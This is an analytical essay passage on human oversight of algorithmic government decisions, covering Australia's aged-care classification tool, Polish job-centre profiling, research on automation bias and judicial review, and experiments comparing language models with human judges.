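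An applicant may qualify for one of eight classifications, only for a more basic programme, or for nothing. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2025) lists the classifications, each of which has a quarterly budget. In November 2025 the budgets ranged from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 a year at level 8, according to *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide from Mable, a company that sells care services. Moving up one level added between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, such as "urgent" or "high", which affects how long the person waits for a package.

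The tool is a rule-based system, as Australia's national audit office says in *Aged care single assessment system*, and the same answers always produce the same result. The department insists that the tool is not artificial intelligence. But some of its numbers come from data, because it uses regression equations to give each compounding factor a statistically estimated weight. The Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers but not these equations, so an applicant could not work out her own classification from the law.

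The calculation does not use the assessor's opinion of how much support the person needs. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?* describes a Senate hearing at which Senator David Pocock asked what the point of assessors was if their qualitative input did not count and they could not override the result. Financial hardship does not seem to count either. Department staff prepared an answer in case anyone asked whether the calculation would allow for hardship or other extenuating circumstances, and it listed the three layers without mentioning hardship.

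Assessors still exercise judgement earlier in the process. They decide, for example, whether a man who says he can manage the stairs really can, and the tool treats their conclusion as fact.

### How assessors lost the power to adjust results

According to the aged care news site HelloCare (2025), the government's May 2025 guide for assessors let them accept or adjust the tool's results. It also encouraged them to consider the older person's goals and add their own recommendations. The software had override buttons.

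The Aged Care Act 2024 took effect on 1 November 2025. Under section 78, an official called an assessment delegate decides each person's classification after the assessor's interview. On 14 October, a senior official in the department pointed out to colleagues, in a note headed "Dot points on override", that delegates must make these decisions according to the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules made under the act.

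Section 81-10 of those rules sets the criteria for each level. The assessor's answers meet the criteria for only one level, and a delegate would have no legal authority to choose another. The delegate still formally makes the decision, but the law removed her discretion over the level without expressly banning overrides.

The minister makes the rules, as the final draft of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025) shows. The phrase "criteria, methods or procedures" could arguably have covered a procedure in which a clinician's view counted. If so, the minister's rules did more than the act to exclude clinical judgement.

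The decision to remove the override was made long before the October emails. Officials told the Senate hearing that it dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about 18 months before the new law began. The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that the government made the decision as part of that budget, and that nobody was consulted on the final algorithm. By April 2025, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Consultation draft aged care rules 2025* (2025) had a division on classification criteria and a section on compounding factors. Yet the guide issued the following month still allowed adjustments.

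Less than two weeks before the launch, officials were still working out what to tell assessors. On 19 October, while they were testing the guidance on example cases, one official wrote that the draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department blacked out the legal advice and most of the discussion before releasing the emails, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people writing the guidance had missed the budget decision, or had hoped to keep some flexibility until lawyers advised against it. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, states that released emails also show the department warning the minister three days before the launch that assessors would have no power to override the result.

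The department published its revised manual on 31 October, the day before the law took effect. Assessors could still override the tool's result to recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a residential home. They could not use the override to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support, a difference of about A$7,700 a year. The software still had an override button and prompted assessors for a reason when they used it. Officials planned to monitor its use and take a "supportive and educational approach" with organisations whose assessors used it in the wrong cases.

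### The case for a fixed result

The government's main argument is that money for aged care is limited and a standard calculation shares it out consistently. This argument is serious because officials who decide like cases often disagree, as the American asylum and disability studies found, and a generous assessor who raises her clients' levels uses money that a stricter colleague's clients may need just as much. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the independent member of parliament Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "robo aged care". In an interview that October, Rae argued that there had "always been human oversight", because a person carried out every assessment before the standard calculation (*Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes*,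 The Weekly Times, 2026).

Rae also defended the system as faster, saying the median wait for an assessment was under a month, compared with up to ten months under the old system. That compares a typical wait with one of the longest. The audit office gives an average of 53.5 days in October 2025, just before the change, which suggests a real but smaller improvement. The wait for an assessment depends largely on the number of assessors, so letting them correct a few results afterwards need not lengthen it much.

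As evidence that the tool works, the department cites 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which informed changes to the algorithm. Without reference answers for comparison, even this many completed questionnaires do not show whether the resulting budgets were right.

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed 22,002 assessments from the 2023 trial to decide whether the data were fit for building a classification system. It did not review the modelling or assess whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, a question it treated as out of scope. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect funding. It also noted that the department might keep a person making the final funding decision, and called that possibility an important consideration in its opinion.

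The review also found little data on some conditions. Assessors had completed the depression scale and the two incontinence scales for fewer than 3 per cent of participants each, or at most about 660 people, probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for using them. Assessors seldom used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. A formula built on such data may work less well for people with dementia or depression than for people with common physical problems, although the review contains no evidence that this happened.

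### What the complaints can show

Critics' first objection is that the tool disregards clinical judgement. Some assessors said it "handcuffs" them. In *Senate Speech*, Senator Paul Scarr described a person with motor neurone disease who had sought more support, and said he was increasingly concerned that assessors could not override the algorithm. The disease usually gets worse, often quickly. An assessor who knows this can foresee that someone who can walk now may soon be unable to, but a score based on present abilities will not reflect that risk unless the designers allowed for the diagnosis.

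Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* makes the more technical objection that the error rates of the 11 measures compound when the tool combines them. If each measure were right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for about 57 per cent of people. This figure overstates the problem because assessors need not use every measure, errors in opposite directions can cancel, and a small error may not change the classification. But near the boundary between levels 7 and 8, a small error could cost someone A$20,000 a year.

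In March 2026 the minister insisted that complaints were minimal, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool*, a collection of news reports. By late April the site was reporting a surge in complaints and an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies. It also reported that hundreds of older people said the tool had downgraded them.

All of this can be true. Rae expected about half a million assessments in the year, so 1,000 complaints would be only 0.2 per cent of them, but still a surge if there had been 100 the year before. The counts also cover different things, since a complaint may be about delay, while a request for review challenges a particular decision. Most people who report a downgrade already had a package to compare with the new result, which a first-time applicant who gets too little does not have.

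Requests for review would probably have risen even if the tool were no less accurate than before. Under the old guidance, an assessor who disagreed with a result could adjust it, and the client might never have known. Now the client has to ask the department in writing within 28 days of receiving the decision. Some people with the strongest grounds will be too ill to ask, and some who do ask will have received the right level. Complaints and review requests therefore cannot show the tool's error rate.

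A review does not fully replace the power that assessors lost. A reviewer who remakes a section 78 decision presumably has to apply the same criteria. She can correct a wrong answer in the file, but if every answer is right and the level is still too low, she, like the assessor, cannot change it.

The dispute over who was to blame concerned the same point. Ryan accused the department of having "missed the point" by faulting the assessors when the tool gave a wrong result, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The department later planned a function for editing completed assessments. In The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, an expert criticised this function for creating inefficiencies and avoiding deeper questions about the tool. Editing lets assessors correct wrong answers,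 but if the formula is at fault, they can change the result only by entering something untrue.

An assessor who is not allowed to change level 3 to level 4 can still record that her client walks less steadily than he does, a temptation Lipsky would have recognised. There is no evidence of how often assessors do this, if they do it at all. But a hidden adjustment is worse than an override with a written reason, because it corrupts the data the department says it will use to refine the algorithm.

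### The Ombudsman's report and the government's answer

The Ombudsman published the investigation report on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's entries led to a result. The Weekly Times adds that the department had introduced the tool without a meaningful risk assessment.

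The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt. One called for a path to review, plain-language explanations, and access to the business rules and algorithms. The department's staff had discussed it thirteen days before the launch. One official wrote that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later, the Ombudsman said the algorithm would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. The official meant that experts could understand the equations if they saw them, while the Ombudsman was concerned that the public had not been given enough information to understand them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outsiders could use it to reproduce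 a result.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct, or how often people received a wrong one. The Weekly Times reports a finding that the tool had produced unfair outcomes, but this cannot show how common they were. The Ombudsman did weaken the department's main evidence by pointing out that its trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. So neither the government nor its critics can say whether the tool would make fewer mistakes than the assessors it overrules.

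The most important of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations was a new legal power for assessment delegates to substitute their own decision. The government accepted six of the ten but not this one, which the department merely "noted". It pointed instead to an escalation route for exceptional cases, which parliament had just passed and which is due to start on 11 January 2027. Rae himself described escalation and override as "importantly different":

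| | Ombudsman's proposed power | Government's escalation route |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for using it | The outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | The tool cannot properly assess the person's complex condition |
| Who uses it | An assessment delegate | An assessor advises, and a department delegate may agree |
| What happens next | The delegate substitutes another decision | The person gets "an alternate clinically informed approach" |

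For example, the tool might put a man with arthritis and poor eyesight at level 2, which does not pay for the help he needs to get out of bed each day. Under the Ombudsman's proposal, the delegate could correct this because the outcome is clinically inappropriate. Under the government's route, he would probably stay at level 2, because his conditions are common ones that the tool was built to assess. That route helps people whom an assessor can identify as unusual, but it can miss the formula's errors in cases that look ordinary.

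A weakness of the Ombudsman's proposal is that a delegate could use the second ground to raise almost anyone's level of care, because more care is in nearly every older person's best interests. Few people would ask for a lower level, so overrides would increase spending or make others wait longer. The government could address much of this concern by adopting only the first ground and requiring the delegate to name the need that the tool had missed. It could then check a sample of these decisions against the test for useful overrides.

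Pressure for a wider power grew in November. A year into its *Support at Home Program* inquiry, the Senate Community Affairs References Committee released an interim report that recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the law changed immediately and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. The government had changed both how it assesses people and what they pay for services, so it is hard to know how much of the harm came from the tool.

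A Senate committee cannot change the law. According to the campaign petition, the Senate had already passed a bill to restore human decisions and the government was blocking it in the House of Representatives. The government has also announced an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms. The review's report is due in the first half of 2027, so the escalation route will start before anyone has reported on how well the formula works.

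### What the judgement was for

If the only test is whether an official has discretion, setting the level of funding now looks suitable for a machine. It did not in May 2025, when assessors could still adjust results. Older people's needs stayed the same over the next six months, but a change in the law replaced a judgement about how much support a person needs with a formal rule about their answers to a set of questions.

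A legislature may make a formula's result binding on assessors, and consistency can be a good enough reason. But assessors could check whether the result would keep the person in front of them safe at home, and the formula does not do this. An assessor who sees that the formula has missed something can now only accept the result or advise her client to ask for a review. Before making such a formula binding, a government needs evidence that the formula gives the right support at least as often as the assessors whose judgement it replaces.

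Australia faces the same choice over disability funding. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* argues that the planned assessments for the National Disability Insurance Scheme resemble the aged care tool more closely than Robodebt does, because a person still conducts the aged care interview. The disability scheme appears to be moving towards similar scoring tools, whose weightings the government has not published.

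The law removes the official's judgement differently in the two schemes. In aged care, the calculated result is the only lawful one. The government's disability bill would let a machine exercise the planner's discretion, so a human might have no part in the decision. Disabled people of working age also have aims that the aged care questions do not cover, such as studying or holding a job, and two people with the same physical score may need very different support. The disability agency could still test its scores while planners remain free to depart from them and record why. This would give it the evidence that the health department lacked when it removed its assessors' power to adjust the results.

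## Making sure the official really decides

Polish job-centre counsellors could override their software, a power that Australia later took from its aged care assessors, but they almost never did. In 2014 the Polish government introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles" by their supposed employment potential. A counsellor interviewed each person, entered the answers and could change the resulting profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed only 0.58 per cent of results. About a third of the unemployed were assigned to the third profile, which excluded them from most job programmes, and they could not appeal.

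Counsellors had reasons not to change the software's result. Anyone who changed a profile had to type a justification, and a message warned that the system recorded every change. The ministry could then inspect the changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail, and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

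### Where attention runs out

Automation bias can lead an official into two kinds of error. She may overlook a forged payslip because the system did not flag it, or she may follow a recommendation to refuse although a letter in the file contradicts it. In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed such errors to how people allocate attention. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip their own check when under mental load. One would expect this from Simon's account of bounded rationality.

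An official with 60 files to sign in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each if she works without interruption. One Polish job centre worked at about this pace, holding 60 to 70 interviews a day at roughly seven minutes each. Across Poland, 69 per cent of the interviews in 2015 lasted four minutes or less.

Seven minutes may be enough to compare a payslip with an income limit, but not to decide whether someone had good cause for missing an appointment. Suppose a proper check, in which the official reads the claimant's letter and rings the employer, takes 20 minutes, and just confirming the recommendation takes two. In a seven-hour day with 60 files, she can check at most 16 and confirm the other 44, which takes 408 minutes, so she really decides only about 16 of the 60 cases she signs.

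She would do well to use her 16 checks on files that look odd, but many errors are in files that look normal. Errors may also be rare. If the system is wrong in one file in 200, she will get a file with an error about once every three or four days. Nearly every check will confirm the system's result, which gives her less and less reason to keep checking.

Even with plenty of time, an official may be unable to decide for herself if she sees only what the system shows her. The British Home Office has introduced AI tools for asylum caseworkers, including one that summarises interviews with applicants. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) concludes that nobody adequately assessed how the tools affect the quality of decisions, and criticises the safeguards against inaccurate information entering them. If a summary leaves out one sentence about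 a threat, the caseworker has no sign that anything is missing unless she reads the whole transcript, which the tool is meant to save her from doing.

A little extra work can also discourage people from correcting an automated system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and when they thought well of AI in general. An override form adds the same kind of work, and a benefits official may have to decide whether to fill one in 60 times a day.

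### When officials follow advice and when they ignore it

Experiments with public decisions have had more mixed results than the Polish figure suggests. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three in the Netherlands, published as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants judged teachers and were given a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in either the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with 904.

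The second experiment also tested for *selective adherence*, which means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again showed no automation bias, but also no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefit scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they may also have differed from the earlier participants before the scandal.

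The finding on automation bias shows only that people trusted an algorithm no more than they trusted an expert, and they may have trusted both too much. Selective adherence, where it occurs, is a separate problem, and an agency that monitors only its overall override rate could miss it. An official could override a respectable share of results and still accept every unfavourable one about a particular group.

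In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) directly measured how wrong advice affects caseworkers' answers. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 hard multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules, such as whether an applicant could deduct the cost of travelling to a doctor. The 31 caseworkers in the control group worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question, and the researchers set in advance how many suggestions would be wrong, from none to 21.

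The control group got 49 per cent of the questions right. Caseworkers with the worst chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, did 8 percentage points better, and those with the best, which were right 96 to 100 per cent of the time, did 27 points better. But on easy questions, which caseworkers mostly answered correctly by themselves, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds.

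Caseworkers also ignored much good advice. Those with the best chatbots scored about 76 per cent on average, but would have scored at least 96 per cent by copying every suggestion. On difficult questions, caseworkers scored 22 per cent without help and only 65 per cent with a chatbot that was always right. They therefore followed too many wrong suggestions and too few correct ones, because they could not tell them apart.

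These caseworkers advise applicants but do not decide claims. The researchers asked them not to use Google or other tools, so they had little to check a suggestion against. More than a third failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because divided attention is probably closer to real working conditions.

Officials who know the case from other sources behave differently. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they explained that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's past and took no account of its present circumstances. They seldom changed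 a decision to match the score. Snow's *From satisficing to artificing*, an earlier interview study of street-level officials, found that most combined the tool with their own judgement, some avoided it, and few deferred to it. Interviews are weaker evidence than transcripts here, since few professionals will volunteer that they defer to a tool.

Deference is therefore not inevitable. It seems most likely when the official has only the system's output to go on, or no time to look at anything else.

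### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, goes further and argues that requiring human involvement in a decision can do harm. He reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require of them. In one of his examples, London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

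His second argument is that, if the first is right, promising human oversight can lead governments to adopt algorithms they would otherwise reject. A government may hesitate to let a doubtful algorithm decide who goes to prison, then adopt it once somebody adds that a judge will have the last word, even if the judge can't catch its errors. The front-line official also becomes the person to blame, although managers and vendors chose the system and she has little control over it.

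Green illustrates this with *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk of reoffending, at sentencing. The court required a written list of warnings about the score and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no point in a score that may only confirm what a judge would have done anyway, since it can improve sentences only by changing some of them. He thinks the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use at all.

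He takes the same position on overrides. He says an agency should improve an algorithm or stop using it if the algorithm is so inaccurate that the agency expects officials to correct it often, or if it leaves out something essential to the decision.

This advice works well for defects that a designer can list and repair, but less well for considerations that nobody can list beforehand, such as what a particular dog meant to a claimant who missed her appointment. An agency can handle those by giving the official a separate question to decide, which is less demanding than supervising a result. If the official decides whether the claimant had good cause before any software calculates the payment, she has no recommendation to defer to.

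Agencies have tried to make people better at reviewing results, with uneven success. Training is the usual proposal. In research that Green cites, automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system's output, so training is not enough, though it may still help. Explaining the recommendations has worked less well. In several experiments, explanations did not help people use predictions well, and in some they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Showing people how a model worked also made them less able to spot its mistakes. An explanation takes attention to read and usually makes the recommendation look more considered.

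Asking people to judge first has had better results. In the experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants predicted a risk before seeing anything from the algorithm. The system then showed them its assessment only when it was likely to be more accurate than theirs. These participants responded more to the advice and made better predictions than those who received advice every time. The people who always saw the algorithm's assessment learned to imitate it, and even their initial predictions began to resemble its past assessments. Officials may therefore offer less of an independent second opinion the longer they work with a system.

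The method requires the official to think about each case before she gets any help, which is hard in seven minutes. Selective advice also needs good data on when people make mistakes, and there may be none for a question such as good cause.

Making people answerable for their decisions also helps. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports research in which people who felt accountable examined decisions more thoroughly and took in more information, and suggests that direct contact with the people affected could have a similar effect. In Poland, however, counsellors had to explain their decisions only when they disagreed with the system. For accountability to improve checking, officials must be as likely to have to explain accepting the system's output as overriding it.

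In two recent field trials, officials did better with an algorithm than without one, which might seem to refute Green. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports on 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where a random selection of cases came to supervisors with a risk score in addition to the usual records. With the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence of wider racial disparities. The February 2026 version of *Better Together?*, by Grimon and Mills, finds that giving child protection workers access to an algorithm cut children's hospital admissions for injury by 21 per cent and reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children.

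Both trials are strong evidence that a score can help officials, but Green accepts that algorithmic advice can make human predictions more accurate. He doubts that officials protect people from the algorithm's mistakes. Neither trial tests this, because that would require a third group of cases decided by the score alone or a set of scores known to be wrong. The faulty scores in Allegheny County came close to such a test by accident, and the screeners there did fairly well. Green mentions that result but gives more weight to the studies against it. Many of those studies concern predictions of crime, where an official has no document that could prove the system wrong.

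He proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and that the public should be able to review the justification and approve or reject it. Getting public approval for every system would be slow. Requiring evidence is harder to dispute, and an agency can provide it without waiting for a new law.

### The duty to find out

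English law already gives officials some obligation to know what they are relying on. The obligation comes from a 1976 House of Lords decision about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which left it a few months to select pupils for them. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the new plan unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original one.

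The minister lost. As Huq explains, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and then taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, and an imperfect selection process alone would not have made it so. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a tolerable selection without them.

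Later courts have limited this duty. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that it is mainly for the public body to decide what to inquire into and how far. A claimant must show that no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not just that further inquiry would have been sensible. The Court of Appeal added in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is that she has the relevant information.

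Huq argues that when an AI system materially influences a decision, the duty should cover the system as well as the case. An official who refuses to waive a debt because a model rates the debtor as able to pay would need some reason to think the model is suitable and reliable for that purpose. How much she needs would depend on the statute and on how heavily she relies on the model. She may need little if it only sorts her in-tray, but if she nearly always follows its ratings, the rationality of her decision could depend largely on whether anyone tested the model on people with irregular earnings.

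The administrative lawyer Paul Craig would change the law more. He doubts that the ordinary test of unreasonableness is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at stake. Huq thinks the existing test is enough, because what a rational official needs to know already varies with the circumstances. A recent case on immigration detention lends this some support. Kumar-Banerjee (2026) writes in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* that the case suggests the home secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry in certain detention decisions than lawyers had thought. But Craig's worry remains for ordinary benefit cases. Under Huq's approach, a claimant would still have to show that the missing information was so important that deciding without it was irrational, and she may not know that a model was involved.

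No official can evaluate a model while working through case files, so in practice the agency has to make these inquiries and pass on what it finds. One page would often be enough to state what the system is for, which records it uses, how often it was wrong when tested, and for which kinds of claimant. An agency that doesn't keep such figures may also have a legal problem. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines how the duty of inquiry applies to public bodies that fail to collect data on their administrative processes.

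### A check on whether review is real

A reviewer who wants to know whether officials really decide can look at five things:

| | What to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The official may lawfully change the result, and does not suffer for it | Staff who change results miss their targets |
| Information | She can open the original file and knows where the system tends to fail | She sees only a score or a summary |
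| Time | The minutes logged per file match what a proper check takes | She approves most files within seconds of opening them |
| Reasons | She explains some acceptances as well as every change | The same sentence appears in hundreds of files |
| Planted errors | She catches most of them and leaves correct results alone | She signs them at the usual rate |

The reviewer should time the work before accepting any description of it. To lighten the load of the official with 60 files, the agency could hire more staff or, where the law allows, let software issue the decisions that formal rules settle. If software issues 40 of the 60 decisions, the official has 21 minutes for each of the other 20, which is enough for the 20-minute check.

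Writing reasons for all 60 files, at two minutes each, would also take two hours and leave five minutes a file for everything else. The agency could instead ask for reasons on six randomly chosen acceptances a day, which would take 12 minutes. The official would not know which six until she had decided, so she would have some incentive to be ready to defend every acceptance.

The override rate is the figure agencies most often have, but a low rate is easy to misread because it can mean either that the system makes few errors or that officials miss most of them. Suppose officials change 58 results in 10,000, the Polish rate, and every change corrects an error. If the system made 60 errors, the officials caught nearly all of them, but if it made 2,000, they caught only about 3%.

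Nor does a low rate prove that officials deferred. In the model of judges' behaviour in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), a judge sometimes follows the recommendation because it is there and otherwise decides as she would have without it. She may still agree with it in the second situation. If *r* is the share of cases in which she simply follows, and *d* is the share of the others in which her own view happens to match, then

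agreement = *r* + (1 − *r*)*d*.

An agreement rate alone is not enough to tell how often officials really decide. In Poland, counsellors agreed with the software in 99.42 per cent of cases. They may have thought about every case and independently reached the software's result that often, or they may have thought about only one case in 20 and disagreed with about 12 per cent of those, accepting the software's result in all the others.

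The Polish case complicates this further, because counsellors exercised much of their judgement while entering the data. The software scored 24 items, eight of them from existing records. Counsellors filled in the rest by matching people's answers to fixed options that those people could not see. The 22 listed obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor recorded "too much competition" for a homeless person, or poor job-seeking skills if the person was dirty. Some made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever the scoring would have produced. These counsellors used their own discretion rather than deferring to the computer, but they did so at a stage where nobody had to give a reason and no log would show it.

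An agency can test whether an official is following the system's recommendations or independently agreeing with them by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of files until she has decided. If her decisions match the recommendation 88 per cent of the time when it is hidden and 99 per cent of the time when she can see it, seeing it changes about one decision in nine. The agency would need reference answers to compare her decisions against to tell whether those changes are improvements.

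The agency can test officials by planting errors. It takes files whose correct result it knows, attaches a wrong recommendation to each and mixes them into ordinary work, with a colleague standing by to stop any wrong decision from reaching a claimant. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of ordinary bags. The errors should be of several kinds, because an official may be good at spotting one kind and miss another. They could include a payslip from the wrong month, a summary that omits a medical letter and a "good cause" refusal that an appeal body has already overturned on the same facts.

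Twenty planted errors are enough to expose a serious problem. An official who catches half of all errors on average would catch five or fewer out of 20 only about 2 per cent of the time, so a score of five is strong evidence that she catches less than half. The test also needs files with correct recommendations, or an official who rejected everything would pass it. The agency should spread the errors over several weeks, because an official who sees several in one morning will start looking for more.

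If an official does poorly, the agency should usually change how the job is set up before blaming her. She may need the original documents, fewer files or a screen where she records her own view before seeing the system's. If she still misses most errors after that, the agency should stop counting her signature as a human decision. It then has to check whether the law would let the system decide alone, and give claimants the safeguards that go with full automation.

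## Whether AI systems capable of judgement should exercise discretion

If officials sign whatever a system recommends, their agency could drop the signatures and let the system decide. That may improve decisions where formal rules settle the result. Decisions that call for discretion are harder to hand over. If the city's hardship scheme lets someone forgive all, part or none of a debt, there are two separate reasons to want a person to choose.

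The first reason given for keeping a human decision-maker is that a machine cannot weigh considerations as different as a debtor's illness, the cost to taxpayers and fairness to people who repaid in full. The second is that a person must answer for the choice, hear the debtor, give their own reasons for the decision and have legal authority to make it. This would apply even if a machine could weigh the considerations perfectly. Experiments with AI models can therefore undermine the first reason but hardly affect the second.

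### The argument from inability

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody knew how to make a computer wise. This was a fair view of the programs of the time, which mostly applied conditions people had written in advance. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer still took a similar view in 2026, writing that an algorithm cannot weigh public interests.

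Tests of early language models gave the argument some new support. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes a test that asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 to decide which side should win a legal dispute. Some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions when researchers repeated them word for word, even on the setting meant to remove randomness. Those models date from 2024, and later ones have been much more consistent in some legal tests.

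### Models and judges on the same cases

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the researcher Shivam Saran repeated two experiments that other scholars had run on American federal judges. In *Judge AI* (2026), they gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 judges had already decided. Some versions included a precedent for upholding the conviction and others a precedent for overturning it. The defendant either regretted the war and worked for reconciliation or publicly ridiculed the court, a difference the experiment's designers treated as legally irrelevant.

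When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while about 40 per cent of the judges did. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite decision to the one they made, a mistake GPT-4o never made in 100 runs.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it first to consider sympathy, and then to decide as a legal realist, who accepts that a judge may depart from a rule to avoid a bad result. Neither instruction made it more lenient towards the sympathetic man. When told to decide as a realist, it used policy arguments to defend the precedent.

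This is weak evidence that a model cannot weigh different kinds of considerations, because a good judge should have ignored the defendant's character in this case. In a debt waiver, by contrast, the decision-maker is legally supposed to consider the debtor's misfortune.

The second experiment, in *Silicon Formalism*, compared a rule with a flexible standard. A woman is badly hurt in a car that her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and similar losses at $750,000. The judge has to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which would cap this amount at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which would not. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a flexible standard that favors the state most closely connected with the dispute, which the designers took to mean the state where both people lived.

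The 61 judges chose the expected law 52 per cent of the time, close to chance, while GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs. If the four versions of the case in each state are weighted equally, the judges chose the expected law about 77 per cent of the time under the rule and 45 per cent under the standard. They also seemed reluctant to limit the woman's award. Applying the law strictly would have capped it in 46 per cent of cases, but the judges capped it in 31 per cent.

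Other models varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92. GPT-4.1 scored only 50 because it always chose the state where both people lived, even under the Wyoming rule that made this irrelevant. When Posner and Saran changed GPT-5's instructions to say that it was taking part in an experiment and should consider sympathy, it still chose the expected law every time. This suggests that its choices are somewhat stable, but the test covered only a small change of wording in a single case.

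Posner and Saran doubt that the judges who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota were all wrong. The standard lists several connections to consider, and one judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been there. If that reading was lawful, the judge was using discretion that the standard allowed. GPT-5 chose the shared home state in all 100 of its South Dakota runs, so it may have treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

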